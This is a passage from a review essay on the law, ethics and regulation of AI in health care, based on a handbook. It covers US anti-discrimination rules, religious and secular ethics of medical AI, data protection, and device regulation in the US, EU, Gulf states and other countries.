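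Patients have not been able to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since *Alexander v Sandoval* (2001), which left enforcement to federal agencies. In July 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI rules. It will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) concludes that people with such claims now effectively have no recourse under Title VI.

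Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act separately bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. In May 2024, two months before the handbook came out, HHS issued a rule under Section 1557 that includes a provision on "patient care decision support tools" (§ 92.210). Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools* notes that the provision covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software, but only if they affect clinical decisions. It therefore probably doesn't cover the double-booking software.

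The provision has three parts, which Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* sets out:

- Hospitals and other covered organisations must not discriminate through their use of these tools.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex or another protected characteristic as an input.
- They must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from the tools they identify.

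The compliance deadline was 1 May 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024). In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider rule that dealt with gender identity. A Federal Register notice (2026) lists those parts, and § 92.210 is not among them. The rest of the rule remains in force, and HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections on race, age and disability.

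How actively it will do so is less clear. The American College of Radiology pointed out in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and was reorganising.

The provision's search requirement also misses Roberts's main example. A hospital has to look for tools that use race as an input, but the cost-based algorithm harmed Black patients without using race, so a hospital could carry out the required search and never examine it. The remaining protection is Section 1557's general ban on discrimination. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so HHS now seems unlikely to pursue a hospital over an unintended racial disparity.

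### What Roberts and Salib propose

Roberts and Salib would use AI itself to address some disparities. Roberts gives an example from Lobel's book. The FDA's database of deaths and injuries from medical devices did not record patients' gender, so researchers used an algorithm to search the reports for gendered pronouns. Of 340,000 incidents, 67% involved women.

A correction algorithm would go further by measuring how much another algorithm's results disadvantaged a group and then adjusting those results. In principle, this could address even accurate predictions that cause social harm, such as those behind the double-booking. Salib has called the idea "big data affirmative action".

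That name suggests why it has become legally riskier since 2024. When HHS changed its Title VI rules, it also removed a provision that let organisations consider race to reach groups they were underserving. A hospital that raised Black patients' scores because of their race could now face a complaint of intentional discrimination. Sometimes there is a safer fix that doesn't require adjusting scores by race. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who studied the cost-based algorithm in 2019, found that they could greatly reduce its bias by having it predict illness as well as cost.

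To address gaps in data, Roberts and Salib propose letting developers first sell a product for the groups their data represents, as long as it is safe and reliable for those groups. Developers would then have a fixed period to collect data on everyone else, which they could fund with revenue from early sales.

Roberts cites Myriad Genetics as a precedent. In 2018 it released a genetic test that was accurate only for women of exclusively European ancestry. After a public outcry, it worked with Cleveland Clinic to get the data it needed to include other women. This shows that a company can close such a gap, but Myriad acted under public pressure. A less famous company might not, so the deadline would need a real penalty, such as withdrawal from the market. In the meantime, physicians would also need clear warnings, or they might use the product on patients it doesn't work for, like the wrongly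 dosed cancer patient in the liability chapter.

### Three kinds of secular ethics

The law currently gives a hospital little reason to look for unintended racial bias, but its staff may still think they ought to. Part III of the handbook is about how to reason through such questions. Nyrup and Cibralic (2024), in *Idealism, realism, pragmatism*, divide secular AI ethics into three modes:

- Idealism sets out moral ideals and applies them to concrete problems.
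- Realism tries to understand the complex social conditions behind an ethical problem.
- Pragmatism looks for methods that let people act together now while leaving room for their moral views to improve.

Suppose a hospital discovers that its triage software, like the software in Roberts's example, predicts cost instead of need. An idealist might start from the principle that equally sick patients should have equal access to care. The software violates this principle, but the principle alone isn't enough to decide what to do when ideals conflict, for example if a fairer version would miss more emergencies overall.

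A realist would ask why Black patients cost less and why the hospital bought software that relied on billing data. She might find that many patients can't afford time off work for appointments, so even perfect software would not get them into care. This explains the problem better, but the hospital still has to decide what to do with the software now.

A pragmatist might bring nurses, patients and managers together to agree on a first step, such as having a nurse check every low-priority score. They would meet again after three months to look at the results, and by then they might have changed their minds about what counts as fair. But a group can agree on something unjust, especially if the patients who lose out don't take part.

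Nyrup and Cibralic see merit in all three modes but think pragmatism has received too little attention. The triage example partly supports them, because the hospital can act before anyone has settled the theory of fairness. But its staff would not know what to fix if someone hadn't first done the realist's work of tracing the bias to billing data.

### Christian ethics

Calo (2024) bases *AI, medicine and Christian ethics* on theological anthropology, the study of what human beings are in relation to God. In medical ethics, the central concept of this field is dignity. Calo thinks the Christian understanding of the person can help people of different beliefs agree on how to use medical AI. He also uses it to criticize some technological futures on specifically Christian grounds.

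He argues that some parts of medical care are irreducibly human, and that this limits what AI can do. He proposes an ethic that starts from ideas such as solidarity, suffering and dependency, which differ from the autonomy that dominates American consent law. The prostate patient has a decision to make, but he is also frightened and dependent on others, so a physician who gives him all the material facts may still have failed him.

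The principle that some medical work is irreducibly human is hard to turn into a rule. Many physicians would agree that software should not tell a patient he is dying, but it is less clear whether software should also be kept from drafting the physician's notes for that conversation.

### Accountability in Islamic law and ethics

In *Islamic ethico-legal perspectives on medical accountability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ghaly (2024) asks who is accountable for medical errors. He examines what classical and contemporary Muslim jurists have written about God, the patient and the physician. A medical intervention with AI, like any other, needs God's permission, the patient's consent and a competent physician.

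Ghaly, El Akoum and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Healthcare Ethics*, explain these conditions for a wider audience. In their account, God owns the human body and the patient holds it in trust. A physician is accountable to the legal authorities and, at a higher level, to God. AI cannot take over either responsibility. In mainstream Islamic thought, only humans, angels and jinn (supernatural spirits) are religiously accountable, and the mental capacity this requires is a gift from God that software cannot acquire by imitating human reasoning.

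Most Muslim scholars require the patient's consent except in emergencies or when public health is at risk. A minority would let a competent physician treat a disease without consent because healing is a noble act. The majority reasons partly from contract law, under which too much uncertainty about the service can invalidate the agreement between physician and patient. Ghaly and colleagues therefore think it reasonable to require physicians to tell patients about AI, especially if it could affect the outcome. They reason that patients may not expect a technology still outside standard practice, so this argument could weaken as AI becomes routine.

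Competence includes skill with medical tools. Most jurists hold an incompetent physician liable for any injury, but some would excuse a physician whose patient knew about the lack of expertise and consented. That disagreement could matter for a physician who can do a task only with AI's help. Ghaly would also expand the traditional framework with new forms of liability for medical teams, licensing institutions and AI developers.

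### Different advice for the same physician

Ghaly and colleagues would give the prostate patient's physician the clearest advice on disclosure, which is to tell him about the AI. A pragmatist would more likely ask the hospital's physicians and patients to agree on a policy and revise it with experience, so her duty could vary by hospital. Calo's ethic bears more directly on how she treats him. Under it, she would have reason to sit with him and explain incontinence herself, even if a chatbot could explain it more clearly.

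The advice also differs on what consent can justify. If a patient agrees to a procedure that will end his life, most of the jurists whom Ghaly and colleagues describe would say that his consent frees the physician from paying compensation, but that she has still sinned. An idealist who put autonomy first might see nothing wrong with what she did.

Their answers on responsibility would affect her more often. A lawyer might tell her she has little to worry about if the developer has agreed to pay for injuries its software causes, as Digital Diagnostics has. On Ghaly's account, she would still have to answer to God for her part in the decision.

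## Health data and regulation in different countries

Developers usually need many patients' records to train and test software that advises physicians. Chapter 7, by Craig Konnoth, covers the data protection law that governs these records. American law protects health data mainly according to who holds it, while European law protects it because it is about someone's health.

### HIPAA and the GDPR

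The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It applies to health insurers, most health care providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and companies that handle records for any of them. If a patient pastes her blood test results into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA protects the hospital's copy but not the chatbot company's. Stanford Law School's *Digital Diagnosis* (2025) lists this narrow scope among the criticisms of the law. By 2025, 19 states had passed comprehensive privacy laws, so her protection depends partly on where she lives.

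The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts health data in a special category, whether a hospital or a chatbot company holds it. WIPO's *Health data governance and standards* explains that a developer who wants to train a model on identifiable records needs a lawful basis under Article 6 and must also meet a condition for sensitive data under Article 9. That condition might be explicit consent, public health or scientific research. If the work is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the developer must also assess its impact on those rights.

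Neither law covers data that no longer identifies anyone, but HIPAA's test is easier to pass. A US hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and full-face photographs, and then share the records for almost any purpose. Under the GDPR, replacing names with codes is usually not enough if someone can still work out who the patients are. HIPAA's list gives developers a clear rule, but it predates modern machine learning, which has probably made it easier to match a "de-identified" record to a person.

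The EU has since made it easier to get data for research through its European Health Data Space regulation, which entered into force in March 2025 and sets up a system for sharing health records. *Artificial intelligence, intellectual property, and human rights* (van Kessel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the regulation requires data holders to make 17 categories of electronic health data available for research, including commercial AI development. Most of these duties start in March 2029, and patients will be able to opt out.

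### Blockchain and trade secrets

A blockchain is a shared record, copied across many computers, in which it is very hard to change an old entry unnoticed. In chapter 8, *The legal considerations of AI-blockchain for securing health data*, Solaiman and Dimitropoulos (2024) argue that blockchain could help AI developers comply with HIPAA and the GDPR. They suggest using it to keep out unauthorised users, check that nobody has altered the data, track patients' consent and reward people who contribute data to research.

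Using blockchain to record consent seems the most practical idea. A hospital could check whether a patient had agreed to a particular study, and an auditor could later confirm when she agreed. The authors' suggestion that blockchain could reduce bias is harder to accept, because proof that nobody has changed a dataset does not show that it included enough women. A permanent record is also hard to reconcile with the GDPR's right to erasure. Developers can partly avoid this problem by storing the medical records elsewhere and putting only a digital fingerprint of each on the blockchain.

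In *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property in Healthcare Technologies* (Chapter 11), Tschider and Ho (2024) discuss developers' secrets. A patent gives a developer exclusive rights for a limited time but requires disclosure of the invention. A trade secret lasts as long as the developer keeps it secret, and it can cover the training data as well as the model. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to withhold the information a physician would need to explain a recommendation.

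Van Kessel and colleagues reviewed 53 laws and treaties that apply to intellectual property in European health AI. They found exceptions to secrecy, but the wording leaves courts to decide how far these go. EU trade secret law, for example, allows disclosure for a "legitimate interest" but does not specify what counts as one. The medical device rules also permit some disclosure of commercially sensitive information in the public interest.

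The EU's Court of Justice considered this conflict in a 2025 case about an automated credit check. As Solaiman describes it, courts may have to weigh a company's trade secrets against a person's right to meaningful information about how an algorithm reached its decision. The ruling may help fewer patients than it seems to, because the right applies to automated decisions and a hospital could argue that its physician made the decision and the software only advised her.

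### The United States

The handbook's chapter 16, by Vasiliki Rahimzadeh, covers how the US regulates medical AI research and development. The FDA decides whether most AI devices can go on sale, and *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) reported that it had authorised almost 1,000. Most came through the 510(k) route described earlier. Solaiman raises the problem of "predicate creep", in which the FDA clears a new AI device because it resembles an older product that may not have used AI.

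The FDA regulates adaptive algorithms mainly through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits the plan with its device, listing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. *From X-Rays to AI* gives the example of Caption Health's software, which estimates how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The FDA created a new class of imaging software with change control plans when it authorised the product.

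The FDA developed its principles for these plans with the Canadian and British regulators. Changes must be "focused and bounded" and stay within the device's original purpose. This approach works well for a company that retrains its model twice a year and tests each version before release. It works poorly for software that keeps learning separately in every hospital, because nobody can list in advance what it will learn. The FDA has therefore made it easier to update an algorithm but not really solved the problem of one that changes by itself.

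In December 2024, five months after the handbook came out, the FDA finalised its guidance on change control plans. In a broader draft in January 2025, it recommended what makers of AI devices should tell it about their data, testing and risks, and said they should have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. Solaiman notes that the FDA's guidance is not legally binding. In January 2026, the agency revised its guidance on decision-support software and wellness products so that it actively oversees fewer of them.

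Once a device is in use, manufacturers must report serious injuries and malfunctions to an FDA database called MAUDE. Solaiman cites research that found that more than 90% of the reports on AI devices were labelled "malfunction", often with too little information to show how serious the problem was. The database is also better suited to recording equipment failures, such as a broken pump, than bias in a model. If software misses more cancers in one group of patients, each case may look like an ordinary diagnostic error, so nobody has an obvious malfunction to report.

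In 2020, Sara Gerke and colleagues proposed that the FDA look at both a device and the system around it, including how health professionals respond to the device's advice. The FDA cannot tell physicians how to practise, but Gerke and colleagues argued that it could require developers to offer training.

### The European Union

In chapter 18, *Governing AI in the European Union*, Minssen, Solaiman and colleagues (2024) cover the AI Act, the EU's rules on devices, data and liability, and generative AI. Their main criticisms are that the rules overlap and that the general ones don't address health care enough.

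The EU has no central agency like the FDA to authorise medical devices. Except for the lowest-risk products, a maker generally hires a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to check devices. A product that passes gets a CE mark and can be sold across the EU. Makers already face delays because there are too few notified bodies, and Solaiman expects the AI Act to make them worse.

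The EU's AI Act adds requirements on data, risk management and human oversight for "high-risk" AI, which includes most AI medical devices. Joint guidance from EU device and AI officials explains that a maker has to comply with both the Act and the device rules, but can combine the paperwork. Most AI devices count as high-risk because the device rules require an outside assessment, so some critics whom Solaiman cites go too far when they describe the CE process as self-certification. They have a stronger point when they question how much the outside assessor, called a notified body, can learn from documents the maker wrote.

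The EU's approach to adaptive algorithms is close to the FDA's. Under the EU's AI Act, if a maker describes future changes when it first applies, those changes do not count as a substantial modification that needs a new assessment. The Act also requires makers to manage risks and monitor performance for as long as the product is in use.

When the handbook came out, the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year, to August 2028. A month later it went further, proposing that medical devices should no longer have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Relying more on sector-specific rules would reduce the overlap Minssen and colleagues criticised, but patients would have only the existing device rules to protect them against problems such as biased training data,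 unless the EU added equivalent requirements.

The Act gives patients few rights of their own. They can complain to a market surveillance authority, which supervises products but does not compensate people. They also have a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only for AI on a separate list, which includes emergency triage systems but not medical devices in general. If software missed a patient's cancer, the patient would normally have to rely on the GDPR or national malpractice law.

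### Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

*Regulating AI in health in the Middle East* (Solaiman, Bashir and Dieng, 2024) argues that the three countries it covers have been at the forefront of the field globally. The claim is most convincing for Abu Dhabi and Dubai, which adopted policies on the use of AI in health care in 2018 and 2021. Few governments had binding rules of this kind even when the handbook came out.

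AI medical devices need authorisation from the Saudi Food and Drug Authority before they can be sold in Saudi Arabia. The authority's 2022 guidance combines Saudi device law with recommendations from the US FDA, the World Health Organization and an international forum of device regulators. Makers have to monitor safety and performance continuously after sale. The guidance also advises them to test devices in normal clinical work and to measure outcomes that matter to patients.

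Solaiman's *Regulating AI-Based Medical Devices in Saudi Arabia* (2024) found it unclear how penalties would work when the same document contains both binding rules and voluntary best practice. A manufacturer may struggle to tell which parts are compulsory. For example, if it tests its software at only one hospital, it might be breaking the law or just not following good advice.

Dubai's policy applies to hospitals, insurers, drug manufacturers, researchers and developers that use local health data. Users must report incidents to the Dubai Health Authority, which can inspect users and impose penalties. Patients and other users must be able to appeal significant AI decisions. Solaiman regards this as a model for other countries. But some of the policy's requirements are hard to apply as written. It requires AI to be free of bias, whereas the FDA accepts that bias may be difficult to eliminate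 completely. It also leaves developers, hospitals and users to agree on who is accountable, without involving the patient.

Qatar has concentrated on research. In 2025, a team led by Solaiman published about 50 pages of nonbinding guidelines for developing health care AI, with the Ministry of Public Health as official adviser. Researchers fill in a checklist on topics such as the model's purpose, its accuracy thresholds and which groups are missing from the data. The checklist covers citizenship and language as well as ethnicity, which makes sense in a country where most residents are foreigners.

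All three countries have data protection laws, and Qatar's, from 2016, was the first detailed one in the region. The laws differ on sending data abroad, which matters to a hospital that uses an American company's cloud software. El-Khoury and Albarashdi (2025), in *Navigating the privacy landscape of healthcare-driven AI in the Middle East*, found that Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Oman give health data extra protection.

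Regulation does not help much if clinicians do not know about it. Alanazi (2025), in *Assessing Clinicians’ Legal Concerns and the Need for a Regulatory Framework*, surveyed 357 health professionals in Saudi Arabia. Only 7% were very familiar with the legal implications of AI, and 89% had no formal training on them. Almost 65% were not confident that AI systems complied with data protection law. Alanazi recruited participants through mailing lists and professional networks, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole country, but the gap is large. Alanazi also notes that Saudi Arabia lacks a specific legal framework for using AI in clinical care. The SFDA can approve a device without determining what physicians should tell patients about it.

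### Other countries and international bodies

**United Kingdom.** Chapter 17 examines how the UK divides responsibility for health AI between institutions, and the role of ethical guidance and device law. The UK device regulator now plans to monitor adaptive systems more closely after release, according to Digital Watch's *UK strengthens AI healthcare governance to ensure safety, equity and system-wide evaluation*. In September, ai@cam (2026) reported that a national commission on health care AI is also emphasising responsibility across the whole system.

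**Singapore.** *Legal governance of artificial intelligence in healthcare devices and services in Singapore* (Chik and Sugumaran, 2024) covers administrative and clinical services as well as devices. Singapore first issued guidelines for health care AI in October 2021. It has since updated them to clarify the responsibilities of developers, hospitals and clinicians, according to MLex's *Singapore updates guidelines on AI in healthcare to tighten governance*.

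**South Korea.** Won Bok Lee's *Regulating artificial intelligence in medical care in South Korea* (2024) describes separate authorities for data, devices and insurance. Approval lets a company sell its software, but hospitals might not buy it unless national health insurance pays extra for its use. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The lawyer Seohyung Lee writes in *AI 기본법 시행 이후 헬스케어 기업의 전략적 변곡점* (2026) that the government is interpreting the Act's "high-impact" category flexibly for health companies. The Act did not reconcile the older laws. Two months before it took effect, parliament's research agency called for a single law on medical data because the existing rules sometimes conflicted, according to MLex's *South Korea needs unified law on medical AI, parliament research says* (2025).

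Chapter 20, by Calvin Ho, is about convergence in how the Greater Bay Area regulates AI software as a medical device. Hong Kong issued a technical reference for AI devices in January 2024. Since November 2024, organisations in all sectors have been able to use a voluntary standard contract to send personal data between Hong Kong and the area's nine mainland cities, according to a presentation by Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office (2024).

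Chapter 15 covers international organisations such as the WHO, whose 2023 guidance recommends managing an AI system's risks from development to use. In July 2026, the WHO and the UN agencies for telecommunications and intellectual property launched a joint guide for health innovators, according to Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines*. Such guidance could help countries with few specialists, but it does not make anyone legally liable to an injured patient.

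### Solaiman's verdict and the True Lifecycle Approach

In 2025, Solaiman wrote that the handbook's survey of governance around the world had revealed "very little progress" on the underlying legal issues in health care. He credits regulators for their work on product safety but says they have mostly left out consent, accountability and ways for patients to get redress. His criticism largely holds for US and EU rules, although the EU's new product liability directive is real progress for patients injured by defective software. The same article proposes a way to fill these gaps, which gives him a reason to stress them.

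The proposed True Lifecycle Approach grew out of the Gulf chapter. Solaiman noticed that Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had each focused on a different stage of an AI system's life, and he combined their approaches.

1. **Research and development.** The team completes a checklist like Qatar's and finds that its images include few patients with dark skin. It collects more before the design is final. Solaiman would like an expert committee to review the checklist and certify the system.
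2. **Market approval.** A regulator like the SFDA checks that the software works for all the patients it is meant for. The team can reuse its records from the first stage as evidence.
3. **Use in practice.** A hospital monitors the software and reports problems, as in Dubai. A patient can appeal against its result to a human expert, an idea Solaiman takes partly from Cohen and colleagues. He also suggests a patients' AI bill of rights, which could include opting out of AI where a suitable human alternative exists.

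The first stage is the most original, because it deals with design choices that are hard to reverse later. But Solaiman also suggests that certification could protect buyers of the software, such as hospitals, against liability claims. Patients injured by a certified system could then be worse off, unless the country also paid compensation without proof of fault. He mentions such a scheme as a possibility, but a proposal meant to put patients first should require it.

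The FDA also describes its policy as a life cycle approach, and its work starts with design and continues after sale. The approaches differ mainly in whom they cover and what patients can do.

| | FDA's total product life cycle | True Lifecycle Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Medical devices the FDA regulates | Any health care AI, including administrative software |
| Main duties fall on | Manufacturers | Researchers, manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians |
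| Main concern | Safety and effectiveness | Safety, plus patients' rights in medical law and ethics |
| If the patient objects | No appeal against the AI's decision | Appeal or complaint, and possibly an opt-out |
| Status | Existing FDA policy | Proposal built from rules in three countries |

No country has yet combined all three stages. Solaiman shows that governments can write rules for each, but not that combining them would prevent injuries.

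### Are the principles of medical law universal?

The approach assumes that the basic principles of medical law are largely universal. Solaiman's examples include respecting patients' autonomy, avoiding harm, keeping records confidential and not discriminating. He accepts that countries apply these principles differently, for example in how much families take part in consent. New Zealand and the Nordic countries compensate some injured patients without requiring a finding of fault.

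Countries that share the same principles can still have rules that differ in important ways. Almost every country may agree that a patient has to consent, but a hospital designing an appeals process needs to know whether a patient's son can appeal for her, or against her wishes. US and EU law both protect confidentiality, but only the GDPR still applies when her blood test results go to a chatbot company. American law and Qatar's guidelines both oppose discrimination, but the US health department no longer treats unintended racial disparities as a breach of Title VI, while Qatar's checklist for researchers includes looking for gaps in their data, whatever they intended.

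The shared principles are therefore a good basis for deciding which questions every country should answer, but they give much less reason to expect the same answers. A regulator could adopt all three stages and still have to settle the hardest points under its own law.

Solaiman is more open about the practical limits. The Gulf examples come from small health systems where central government can coordinate hospitals and regulators. He concedes that the first stage would be hard to fit into the FDA's existing bureaucracy and that the whole approach could add cost and paperwork in the EU. It might also duplicate the work of research ethics committees. He suggests adding only what a country lacks, so one that already monitors devices well might need only an appeals process.

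Solaiman also suggests that poorer countries could skip older models of regulation by borrowing the best rules from several places, as Saudi Arabia did. That would save them years of drafting, but they would still need people who understand AI, medicine, law and ethics to review the applications. He says that even the wealthy Gulf states struggle to find such people.
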